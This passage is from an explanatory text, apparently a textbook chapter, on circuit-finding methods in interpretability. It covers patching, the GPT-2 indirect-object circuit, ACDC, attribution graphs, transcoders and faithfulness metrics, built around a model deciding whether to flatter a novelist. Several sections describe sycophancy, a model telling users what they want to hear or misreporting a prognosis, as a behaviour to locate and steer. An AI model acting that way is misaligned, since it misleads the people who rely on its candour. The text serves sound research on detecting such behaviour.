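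Neither method shows how components connect, because changing one component also changes every later component that depends on it. Path patching restricts the change to one route by replacing head A's activation only in what component B receives from it. Other components that read from A still receive the original. Heimersheim and Nanda use this to test whether A affects the output only through B, or affects it directly while B merely strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. For the novelist's model, path patching could show whether the head that carries the readers' verdict affects the reply directly or through a block that also receives information about her hopes.

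### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known success of these methods is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model finishes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

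Wang and colleagues measured the log-probability of "Mary" minus that of "John", which averaged 3.56 over their sentences. Working backwards from the output, they used path patching to replace what each head sent directly to the output with its activation from a sentence containing three unrelated names. Three late heads strongly raised the score of "Mary". These heads attended to "Mary" and seemed to copy it. To check this, they gave the heads other names to copy, and the right name was among the top five outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

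They next looked for whatever made those three heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John", and then for whatever that depended on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups:

| Heads | Role |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | use that record at the second "John" to signal that the name is a repeat |
| Duplicate token heads | give the same signal by attending straight from the second "John" to the first |
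| S-inhibition heads | carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover heads | attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | take over the copying when researchers remove the name movers |

The S-inhibition heads carry information about the repeated name, "John", mostly as the position where it first appears and less as the name itself, so this part of the circuit works somewhat like a pointer in a computer program.

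When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation, the margin stayed within 0.46 of the original 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the full model's performance. They also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name, "John", 23 percent of the time instead of 0.7 percent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

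The account is still incomplete. Removing all the name movers at once lowered the margin by only 5 percent, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the margin itself. They left the MLP blocks unexplained, although the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP block after the first layer.

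Even a careful score can miss some of a model's failures. The model ranked "Mary" above "John" in 99.3 percent of the test sentences, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80 percent for the same model, probably because it sometimes ranks a third word above both names. A circuit that explains the margin between "Mary" and "John" may not explain those failures.

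### Automated search

Tracing the circuit by hand took a lot of intuition and many separate experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose edges run from the output of one component to the input of a later one. It starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and makes the edge carry its activation from the corrupted prompt. If the model's predictions hardly change, it removes the edge for good. In symbols, where $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current circuit and $H'$ the circuit without the edge, it removes the edge if

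$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's. A larger threshold τ gives a smaller but less accurate circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all of them by hand. It was less reliable on other tasks. The results depended heavily on the corrupted prompts and the metric, and in one case on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges.

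ACDC also tended to miss components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. In a search for value circuits, a component that pushes the novelist's model towards flattery could matter as much as one that pushes it towards candour. The search should therefore keep the sign of each effect, as the Residual Competition Maps in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) do.

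Testing thousands of edges one by one is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. Attribution patching uses the gradient of the margin, which gives the effect of a very small change in each activation, and assumes that a large change has a proportional effect:

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupt}})\cdot\nabla_a m$$

One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every component at once. The costs for one pair of prompts are therefore very different:

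| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 2, plus 1 for each component | 0 |
| ACDC | up to 1 for each edge, about 32,000 in GPT-2 small | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Edge attribution with integrated gradients, 10 steps | about 12 | 10 |

Attribution patching fails when the effect of a change is far from proportional to its size. Suppose the margin equals $\text{ReLU}(a-1)$, which stays at zero until $a$ passes 1, and $a$ is 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean one. Real patching would raise the margin by 1. But the gradient at $a=0$ is zero, so the estimate is also zero, and the researcher would discard a component that matters. The estimate can also be too large, when the margin changes steeply at first and then levels off, as it can once a head puts nearly all its attention on one word.

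Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs. With ten steps, the points here are 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2. The gradient is 0 at five of them and 1 at the other five, which averages 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives 1, the correct answer. The version for edges, which researchers abbreviate to EAP-IG, scores the edge from a component's output $u$ to a later component's input $v$ as

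$$(u_{\text{clean}} - u_{\text{corrupt}})\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\left(x_{\text{corrupt}} + \tfrac{i}{T}(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{corrupt}})\right)$$

where $x$ is the list of vectors that represents the prompt at the model's input and $T$ is the number of steps. The points in between are mixtures of two prompts, which don't correspond to any text the model could receive.

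Even with averaging, EAP-IG can perform much worse than ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits of equal size from the two methods in models with more than 160 million parameters. The EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79 to 99 percent. Poor estimates may be only part of the reason. EAP-IG scores each edge with the rest of the model intact, whereas ACDC tests each edge in the circuit that remains after earlier removals. This difference matters if some components take over when others are removed, as the backup name movers do. This explanation also fits *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al., 2025), which found that an attention head's role depends on which other heads are active.

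A sensible compromise is to shortlist components with attribution patching and then test them with activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise suggest starting with large parts, such as whole layers, and moving to smaller ones. The same methods work on single neurons, or on the features that sparse autoencoders learn and attribution graphs connect.

### Why values are harder

The indirect object task suits these methods unusually well because the correct answer is a single token and researchers can generate hundreds of sentences that differ only in the names, places and objects. Comparing "Not" with "Yes" also reduced the novelist's case to a single token, but a real reply might begin, "I loved the ferry chapter, and I can see how much work has gone into this. Before you send it out, though, I'd look at the ending again."

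An honest reply and a flattering one could start with the same twenty words. Patching the prediction of the first word would then find nothing, because both replies start with "I". No other single word works, since an honest model can say that a book isn't ready in hundreds of ways. The researcher can compare the probabilities of two complete replies, but in a reply of 200 tokens, only a few may say that the book isn't ready. The other tokens add noise, and components that affect style or length may get higher scores than those that affect honesty.

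The words the model has already written in its reply also affect what it writes next. After "I don't think the ending", a negative word becomes likely in almost any model, because the sentence already implies criticism. Components that raise that word's probability may only keep the text consistent. The components that made the reply honest could have acted several words earlier, or at the end of the prompt. They may also have acted a little at many positions, so that patching any one position has almost no effect.

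### Methods for long replies

Two studies from 2026 adapt patching to these conditions. Cheng and colleagues studied how a refusal direction spreads through a model after a researcher adds it. They compare two runs on the same prompt, one with steering and one without. They generate the steered reply, then feed it back to the model token by token. At each position, they compare the most likely next token with and without steering. They exclude positions where the two match, which removes much of the noise from irrelevant words. They then use EAP-IG to score every edge at the remaining positions, and average the scores over positions and replies.

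In three models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, circuits with 8 to 11 percent of the edges recovered 85 percent of the steering effect. The edges outside the circuit recovered almost none of it, and a random circuit twice as large recovered less than 10 percent. These results are better than the comparison with ACDC might suggest, but the circuits contain 900 to 16,100 edges, and Cheng and colleagues could enlarge them until they reached the target.

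Holding all attention weights at their unsteered values during steering reduced performance by only 8.83 percent, so the added direction mostly changes what the heads copy and has little effect on which positions they copy from. But the circuit describes what happens after someone adds a direction from outside, on prompts where this reversed the model's behaviour. An unsteered model might reach the same decision through other parts.

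Sankaranarayanan and colleagues start with ordinary contrasts instead. Their method, generative causal mediation, uses pairs of prompts whose long replies show opposite behaviours, such as verse and prose. They patch one attention head at a time and measure how much this changes the likelihood of one whole reply relative to the other, a measure much like a preference margin. They rank the heads by this effect, steer only the highest-ranked ones, and see what the model writes.

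They tested the method on refusal, verse and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. They tried many steering strengths and numbers of heads, and averaged the success rates over all of them:

| How they chose the heads | Average success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 40% |
| Attribution patching | 40% |
| Linear probes | 34% |
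| Random choice | 27% |
| Removing heads one at a time | 26% |

Attribution patching did as well as the method it approximates, which requires far more computation, so it should make large models easier to search. Causal methods also beat probes on average, but probes did better in some cases, such as with one type of steering for verse in the Qwen model. At the best settings, steering at most 5 percent of the heads succeeded at least 80 percent of the time, except for refusal in one model.

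*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a causal criterion, choosing heads that are both necessary and sufficient for toxic text. A single score combines the two directions of patching.

Sycophancy is the behaviour closest to the novelist's problem, and the evidence for its location is the weakest. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues could remove sycophancy from the Qwen model's replies every time by steering a random 3 percent of its heads. If random heads work that well, success with the highest-ranked heads is weak evidence of where the behaviour comes from. On other sycophancy datasets, the steering succeeded only 10 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 80 percent for refusal. The heads and directions they found may reflect how the original prompts expressed an opinion more than a general tendency to please. A researcher who finds such heads using the novelist's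 conversation should therefore patch them in both directions on the patient's prognosis before she treats them as candidates for honesty.

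## Tracing circuits through learned features and weights

Attention heads and neurons are convenient to patch because the architecture already separates them, but a network's computations may not follow those boundaries. Because of superposition, one neuron can take part in several unrelated features, and one feature can involve many neurons. A computation can also be spread across several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) studied a small four-layer language model in which one head attended mostly to the previous token and several others in the same layer also attended to recent tokens. Removing one small piece of the layer's weights, spanning all these heads, sharply reduced the behaviour.

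If the novelist's model produces candour through six heads in this way, patching them one at a time may give six small effects, and the researcher may discard all six. Researchers have therefore tried to learn better units from a network's activations or weights, and to trace circuits between those units.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

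$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The list $f$ is much longer than $h$, but most of its entries are zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the matching entry of $f$ is the amount of it to add. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

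The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises feature activity, so that few features are active at once. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ must have length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the second term by halving every entry of $f$ and doubling the columns.

SAEs are attractive in a search for values mainly because they need no labels. A probe for honesty can only find what the researcher labelled as honesty, but an SAE's dictionary may contain a feature she hadn't thought of, such as one that is active when the truth would disappoint somebody. She can read the texts on which the feature is most active, name it, and patch or steer it like any other component.

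However, the activity penalty can split up the concept she is looking for. Suppose a model represents honesty and medicine as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and a patient's question about a prognosis activates both at strength 1. Two separate features would incur a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature for "honesty about medicine", pointing halfway between the two directions, rebuilds the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt2$ and a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. If the dictionary has room, training will favour the combined feature, and the honesty feature will then not activate on medical questions.

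Feature splitting is the division of a concept into narrower features. In absorption, narrow features take over some of the cases that a general feature would otherwise cover. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Splitting could badly mislead someone testing shard theory, because separate honesty features for novels, prognoses and code would look like separate shards even if the network used a single direction for all three.

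### Transcoders and the replacement model

An SAE describes activations at one place in the network. It doesn't explain how the features in one layer produce those in the next, because the MLP block between them mixes its inputs nonlinearly. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so researchers can replace the block with the transcoder.

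Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ as the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ as the predicted MLP output, it computes

$$a^\ell=\text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

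JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Letting features write to many layers shortens the circuits. With ordinary transcoders, a graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders merged these into features in the first layer. If the original model passes the signal along step by step, the shorter graph omits those steps.

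(A crosscoder is a close relative that reads activations from several layers, or from two models, and rebuilds all of them from one shared set of features. It is useful for comparing a model before and after preference training.)

Replacing every MLP block in this way gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder had 10 million features. They tested the replacement model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, and its top prediction matched the original's on about half of them. That is impressive with only 88 active features per token on average, but it is too low to explain a particular reply.

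They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds back the transcoder's error at each layer and position, and fixes the attention patterns and normalising factors at their values from the original run. This guarantees that its output matches the original model's exactly, so the match doesn't show that both models reach the output in the same way.

### Building an attribution graph

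An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model arrived at one token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the candidate output tokens. Because attention and normalisation stay fixed, each feature's effect on the input of a later one is linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ measures how far the source's output, after travelling through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, lies along the direction that the target reads. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

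Suppose the novelist's model has a feature for delivering bad news, with a threshold of 0.6 (all numbers here are invented). A feature for failed endings, with activation 3 and weight 0.5, contributes +1.5. A feature for long effort, with activation 2 and weight −0.4, contributes −0.8. If the error nodes add 0.2, the total is 0.9 and the bad-news feature becomes active. A graph like this would show how the verdict and the sympathy combine, which patching alone doesn't reveal.

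Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, then $M^2$ covers all routes of two steps, $M^3$ those of three, and the total influence along all routes is

$$B=M+M^2+M^3+\dots=(I-M)^{-1}-I$$

A route's contribution is the product of its edges' shares, so a route with two edges of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2. Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, and typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20 percent. Researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

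Ameisen and colleagues treat the finished graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59, one path computes the last digit and others compute the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98. That fits the graph, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8 and the approximate size was unchanged. But reversing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2.

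They also found that, across many pairs of features, the influence the graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second of ablating the first. Changes in the local replacement model and in the original model had similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the effects diverged increasingly over later layers. This is worrying for values, because the route from a weak ending to a frank reply could easily pass through many layers. The tests of individual graphs were also lenient, because they usually changed whole groups of features at the layers where the effect was largest.

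### What the graphs leave out

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also traces refusals, in which "harmful requests" features received input from features for many specific kinds of harm. An honesty circuit might have the same structure, with features for weak novels, bad prognoses and faulty code all giving input to a general feature for unwelcome truths.

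Fixing the attention patterns leaves out one of the most important parts of the explanation. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it answered "B" because of a feature active on the correct option. It didn't show how the model picked out that option, because the model did so through attention. For the novelist, a graph could show that the readers' verdict influenced the reply without explaining why the model attended to the verdict more than to her four years of work. This omission can matter more in some cases than others, since fixed attention made little difference in Cheng and colleagues' steering experiments on refusal.

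The graphs also show only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model makes something up may require explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph omits them when they are. Honesty might likewise depend on suppressing flattery. Researchers can look for inactive features by comparing matched prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented Michael Batkin, and examining features that are active in only one.

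The dictionary also leaves gaps. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and spelling, and it refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Unusual prompts like this one are often the most important for testing a model's values.

Each graph also covers only one prompt, and graphs are hard to combine when the features are too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. If no general feature exists for saying "during", there may not be one for being honest either. The transcoder's weights between features are the same for every prompt, but many of the largest connect features that are never active together. Weighting the connections by how often features are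 active together removes much of this interference, but it handles suppression poorly, because a feature that successfully suppresses another is rarely active alongside it.

An outside test on a known circuit gave mixed results. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and studied how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of years before it. The transcoder also produced features that favour larger numbers, but some hardly depended on the starting year, and one was relevant only when that year ended in 11. Another influential feature favoured smaller numbers. Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, and combining several prompts might have given a clearer picture.

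Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, but researchers can share trained ones. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, free software for popular open-weight models, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications by researchers from five organisations. However, *circuit-tracer* works only on models for which someone has already trained transcoders.

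### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Researchers adopted these dictionaries largely because they expected circuits of ordinary neurons to be too large and too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place, at the MLP block's output. By that point the block has projected its neurons back down, and single entries have no special role. Before that projection, each neuron goes through the nonlinear function separately, which makes training more likely to produce individually meaningful neurons.

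They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with a plural verb, and they measured the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one. They used 300 matched pairs to find each circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. Circuits made from neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made from the block's outputs, but somewhat larger than those made from SAE features.

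A better way of scoring neurons closed the remaining gap. The method, RelP, resembles attribution patching but takes the gradient in a simplified model in which attention patterns, normalising factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function stay fixed:

$$\text{score}(v)=(v_{\text{clean}}-v_{\text{corrupt}})\cdot\frac{\partial m_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial v}$$

This takes one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues then tested the selected neurons in the original model. A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly when they set everything else to its average. Removing those neurons instead almost completely destroyed the behaviour.

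They also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked out 23 with clear descriptions. These formed the same kinds of groups that Anthropic had found with transcoders in a different model. Suppressing the "Texas" group made Llama name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. However, steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer.

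Individual neurons fit these labels less well than the groups do. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group to words ending in "un". A small circuit for one task therefore doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, and superposition may still be common. The grammar tests also measure something much narrower than any value, and the main comparison used SAEs from one family with one dictionary size.

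Even so, this approach looks like the most practical one to try first on the novelist's model. It needs no dictionary, has no error nodes, and works without matched pairs, which are hard to write for values. Researchers could apply it to the same model before and after preference training without training anything new. They would still have to explain the attention patterns separately and make sense of several hundred neurons for each prompt.

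### Taking the weights apart

Transcoders learn to imitate a network's computations, and the imitation may work differently from the original. Braun and colleagues instead split up the weights that do the computing. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

Each piece measures how far its input lies along one direction, $V_c$, and writes a multiple of another direction, $U_c$. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A piece can extend across several attention heads, which made it possible to find the previous-token behaviour they share.

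For each token, a second network predicts how important each piece is, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Leaving aside the remainder, Braun and colleagues then replace the matrix with

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^{\top},\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1$$

Removing all or part of an unimportant piece, one with $g_c=0$, should barely change the model's output. Training tests this with random values of $m_c$ and with values that an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible.

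This is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose one piece adds 2 to the score of "Not" and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the novelist's reply unchanged, so a method that tests only joint removal would classify both as irrelevant. Removing either one alone changes the score, so Braun and colleagues' method would keep both. A model that has learned both candour and flattery might well contain such pairs.

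They decomposed a model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, of which it uses 205 per token on average. They then looked for the pieces that make it complete "The princess lost" with "her". When they optimised only for the right answer, six pieces were enough. When they also required the circuit to withstand harmful changes to the other pieces, they needed 150:

| Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | Probability with the most harmful partial removal of the rest |
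|---|---|---|
| All (the original model) | 0.586 | not applicable |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces are easy to interpret, with one path carrying "female" forward from "princess" and another predicting a pronoun after "lost". But they favour "her" more strongly than the original model does, because they leave out the parts that support other words. If a six-part honesty circuit made the novelist's model franker than it really is, we should suspect a similar omission. Even the larger circuit is incomplete, as its 0.443 under harmful removal shows.

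Parameter decomposition could be most useful for studying how preference training changes a network's weights. Braun and colleagues suggest directly decomposing the difference in weights before and after training, which might show whether training created new components or strengthened old ones, but so far this is only a proposal. Their method also seems to avoid splitting one component into several, because giving it more components to work with didn't increase the number it used.

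The main obstacle is that the model is too small to have many values to find. With 67 million parameters, it can complete "The princess lost", but it can't judge a manuscript. The decomposition is also lossy. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text only about as well as it had after 8 to 12 percent of its training. A stronger optimiser could still wreck the model's output by changing only supposedly unimportant pieces. The graphs show how strongly one piece affected another on a given prompt, but not the rule that connects them.

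### Training with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a model so that its circuits are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For example, if each neuron takes input from 1,000 others, there are a million two-step paths into any one neuron, compared with 25 if each takes input from five.

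They then removed every part that a model didn't need for a simple task, such as closing quoted text in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was often small enough to follow by hand. In the circuit for the quotation mark task, one part detects the opening mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the quoted text.

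Such a model would be a good place to study how two considerations combine in a value judgment, because there would be few connections to check. But sparser weights made the models less capable at a given size, and Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A circuit found in a specially trained model also may not exist in the ordinary model that answered the novelist. Gao and colleagues reported early results on linking sparse models to existing dense ones, but the method would have to work much better before anyone could use it to explain a commercial chatbot's honesty.

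### How ambitious should interpretability be?

Because even a model's choice of pronoun has been only partly explained, some researchers doubt that full mechanisms are the right goal. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should start from a concrete safety problem, measure progress on a task that stands in for it, and try simple methods before complicated ones. If the problem is flattery, a probe that reliably detects it in new conversations would count as a success, even if nobody could trace the circuit behind it.

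Some of the evidence above supports them. Arora and colleagues note that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries in practice. Braun and colleagues edited one piece of their model by hand to make it complete every emoticon as a surprised face. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The hand edit did better on one measure, side effects on general text, but only against fine-tuning on ten examples.

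Braun and colleagues still aim to reverse engineer whole networks, and they too have practical reasons. They argue that if an explanation doesn't correspond to the weights that do the computing, it is hard to predict what an edit will do or how the model will behave on unfamiliar data. They also want explanations of the model's behaviour on single prompts to combine into explanations of its broader behaviour, so they require that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination.

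For a developer who wants to reduce flattery by next month, the DeepMind team's advice seems clearly better. But a flattery probe that works on conversations about novels may have learned to detect compliments, much as the tank classifier learned to detect brightness, and it could then miss a model that misreports a prognosis without complimenting anyone. More test conversations will catch some of these failures. Understanding the mechanism behind flattery could reveal failures nobody thought to test for, but researchers can't yet trace that mechanism completely enough in a model capable of giving a prognosis.

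## Testing whether a circuit causes the behaviour

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a neural network into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing whether those proposals are right. Suppose a search has left a researcher with forty attention heads and neurons that she calls an honesty circuit. She picked them because intervening on them changed the model's honesty score, so she now needs experiments that could show she is wrong about the circuit.

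### Four properties of a circuit

A circuit is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when researchers ablate everything else in the model. It is necessary if the behaviour disappears when they ablate the circuit and leave everything else alone. It is complete if it contains every part the model uses for the behaviour, including backups and parts that push the other way. It is minimal if removing any one part makes a difference under at least some condition. (The condition may be that another part is already gone, since a backup does nothing until then.)

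The table applies these, using invented numbers, to the margin of "Not yet" over "Yes, now" when the early readers say the ending fails. The margin is 3 in the full model and 1 when every component is set to its average over both prompts.

| Property | What she ablates | Result for the circuit | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | everything outside the circuit | the margin stays near 3 | it falls towards 1 |
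| Necessity | only the circuit | the margin falls towards 1 | it stays near 3 |
| Completeness | the same few parts, in the circuit and in the full model | both margins fall by similar amounts | the circuit's margin falls by 1.7 and the model's by 0.1 |
| Minimality | one part, alone and together with others | the part matters in at least one case | it never matters |

The whole network is trivially sufficient and complete, so only minimality rules it out. Completeness is the hardest property to establish, because a circuit with forty parts has about a trillion subsets that a researcher could remove. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small did well on sufficiency but fell short on completeness.

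### The faithfulness score

Researchers usually report sufficiency as a faithfulness score:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m(\text{circuit})$ is the margin with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\text{nothing})$ is the margin with every component ablated. If the forty parts alone give a margin of 2.5, the score is

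$$\frac{2.5-1}{3-1} = 75\%$$

The subtraction matters because the ablated model is still more likely to answer "Not yet". Without it, the circuit would score 2.5 divided by 3, or 83 percent, and a circuit with no parts would score 33 percent. The 87 percent for the indirect object circuit is also a plain ratio, with nothing subtracted. This probably makes little difference there, since a model with no information about the names should give "Mary" and "John" similar scores.

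Scores can also exceed 100 percent. If the forty parts gave a margin of 3.4, the score would be 120 percent, probably because the circuit leaves out parts that lower the margin, as the six-piece circuit for "her" did. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses a score of the same form for activation patching but caps it at 100 percent, which would hide this kind of omission.

### Causal scrubbing

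A circuit can be faithful even if the researcher has described it wrongly. She may believe a head carries the readers' verdict when it carries the gloomy tone of the message. Causal scrubbing, a method Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests the description. If a part computes only what she says it computes, she should be able to replace its activation with one from any other input for which that computation gives the same answer, without disrupting the behaviour.

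Suppose she claims that the head encodes only whether early audiences disliked the ending. She runs the novelist's message, but replaces the head's activation with the one it has on a message about a play whose preview audience hated the last act. She makes similar replacements at each earlier step of the circuit, and replaces activations outside the circuit with ones from random messages. If the margin stays near 3, her description passes this test. If it falls to 1.2, either the head also encodes something else, such as the fact that the work is a novel, or she left out a part that matters.

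Vague or overloaded descriptions pass too easily. If she says that the head carries both the verdict and the exact wording of the message, only near-copies of the message can serve as replacements, and the margin will hardly move. She should therefore also make the opposite swap, using an activation from an example in which a play delighted its audience, which should push the margin down towards −1.

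The strictest version treats every route from input to output separately, so each can have its own replacement. A model with 32 layers has 64 attention and MLP blocks, and information can pass through each block or skip it, which gives $2^{64}$ routes (about 18 billion billion) even at a single token position. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) leaves such tests out of its experiments because the number of routes grows exponentially with depth.

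### The score depends on how researchers ablate

Miller and colleagues studied how much a faithfulness score depends on the details of the ablation. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then retested the indirect object circuit:

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate single connections instead of whole heads | much higher |
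| Use activations from another sentence instead of averages | lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those outside the circuit's specified positions | lower |
| Compute the averages over more sentences | higher |

The version that best matched the original hypothesis ablated connections at specific positions, and its median score was well over 100 percent.

The score also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the margins first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 percent. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 138 percent. In the real data, Miller and colleagues found that a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model well on average partly because scores that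 were too high and too low cancelled out.

Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers compiled from code, whose true algorithms are known, to show that whether a connection counts as part of a circuit can depend on how it is tested. One of these transformers computes what share of the characters so far are the letter "x". An attention head in it needs to know each token's position, and the positions are the same for every input. Replacing that information with zeros destroys it, so the connection that carries it belongs to the circuit. Replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing, so by that test the connection doesn't belong. An earlier comparison had judged three search algorithms against the circuit defined by replacement with zeros, although they searched by swapping in activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues judged them against a circuit defined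 by the same kind of swap, all three recovered it perfectly.

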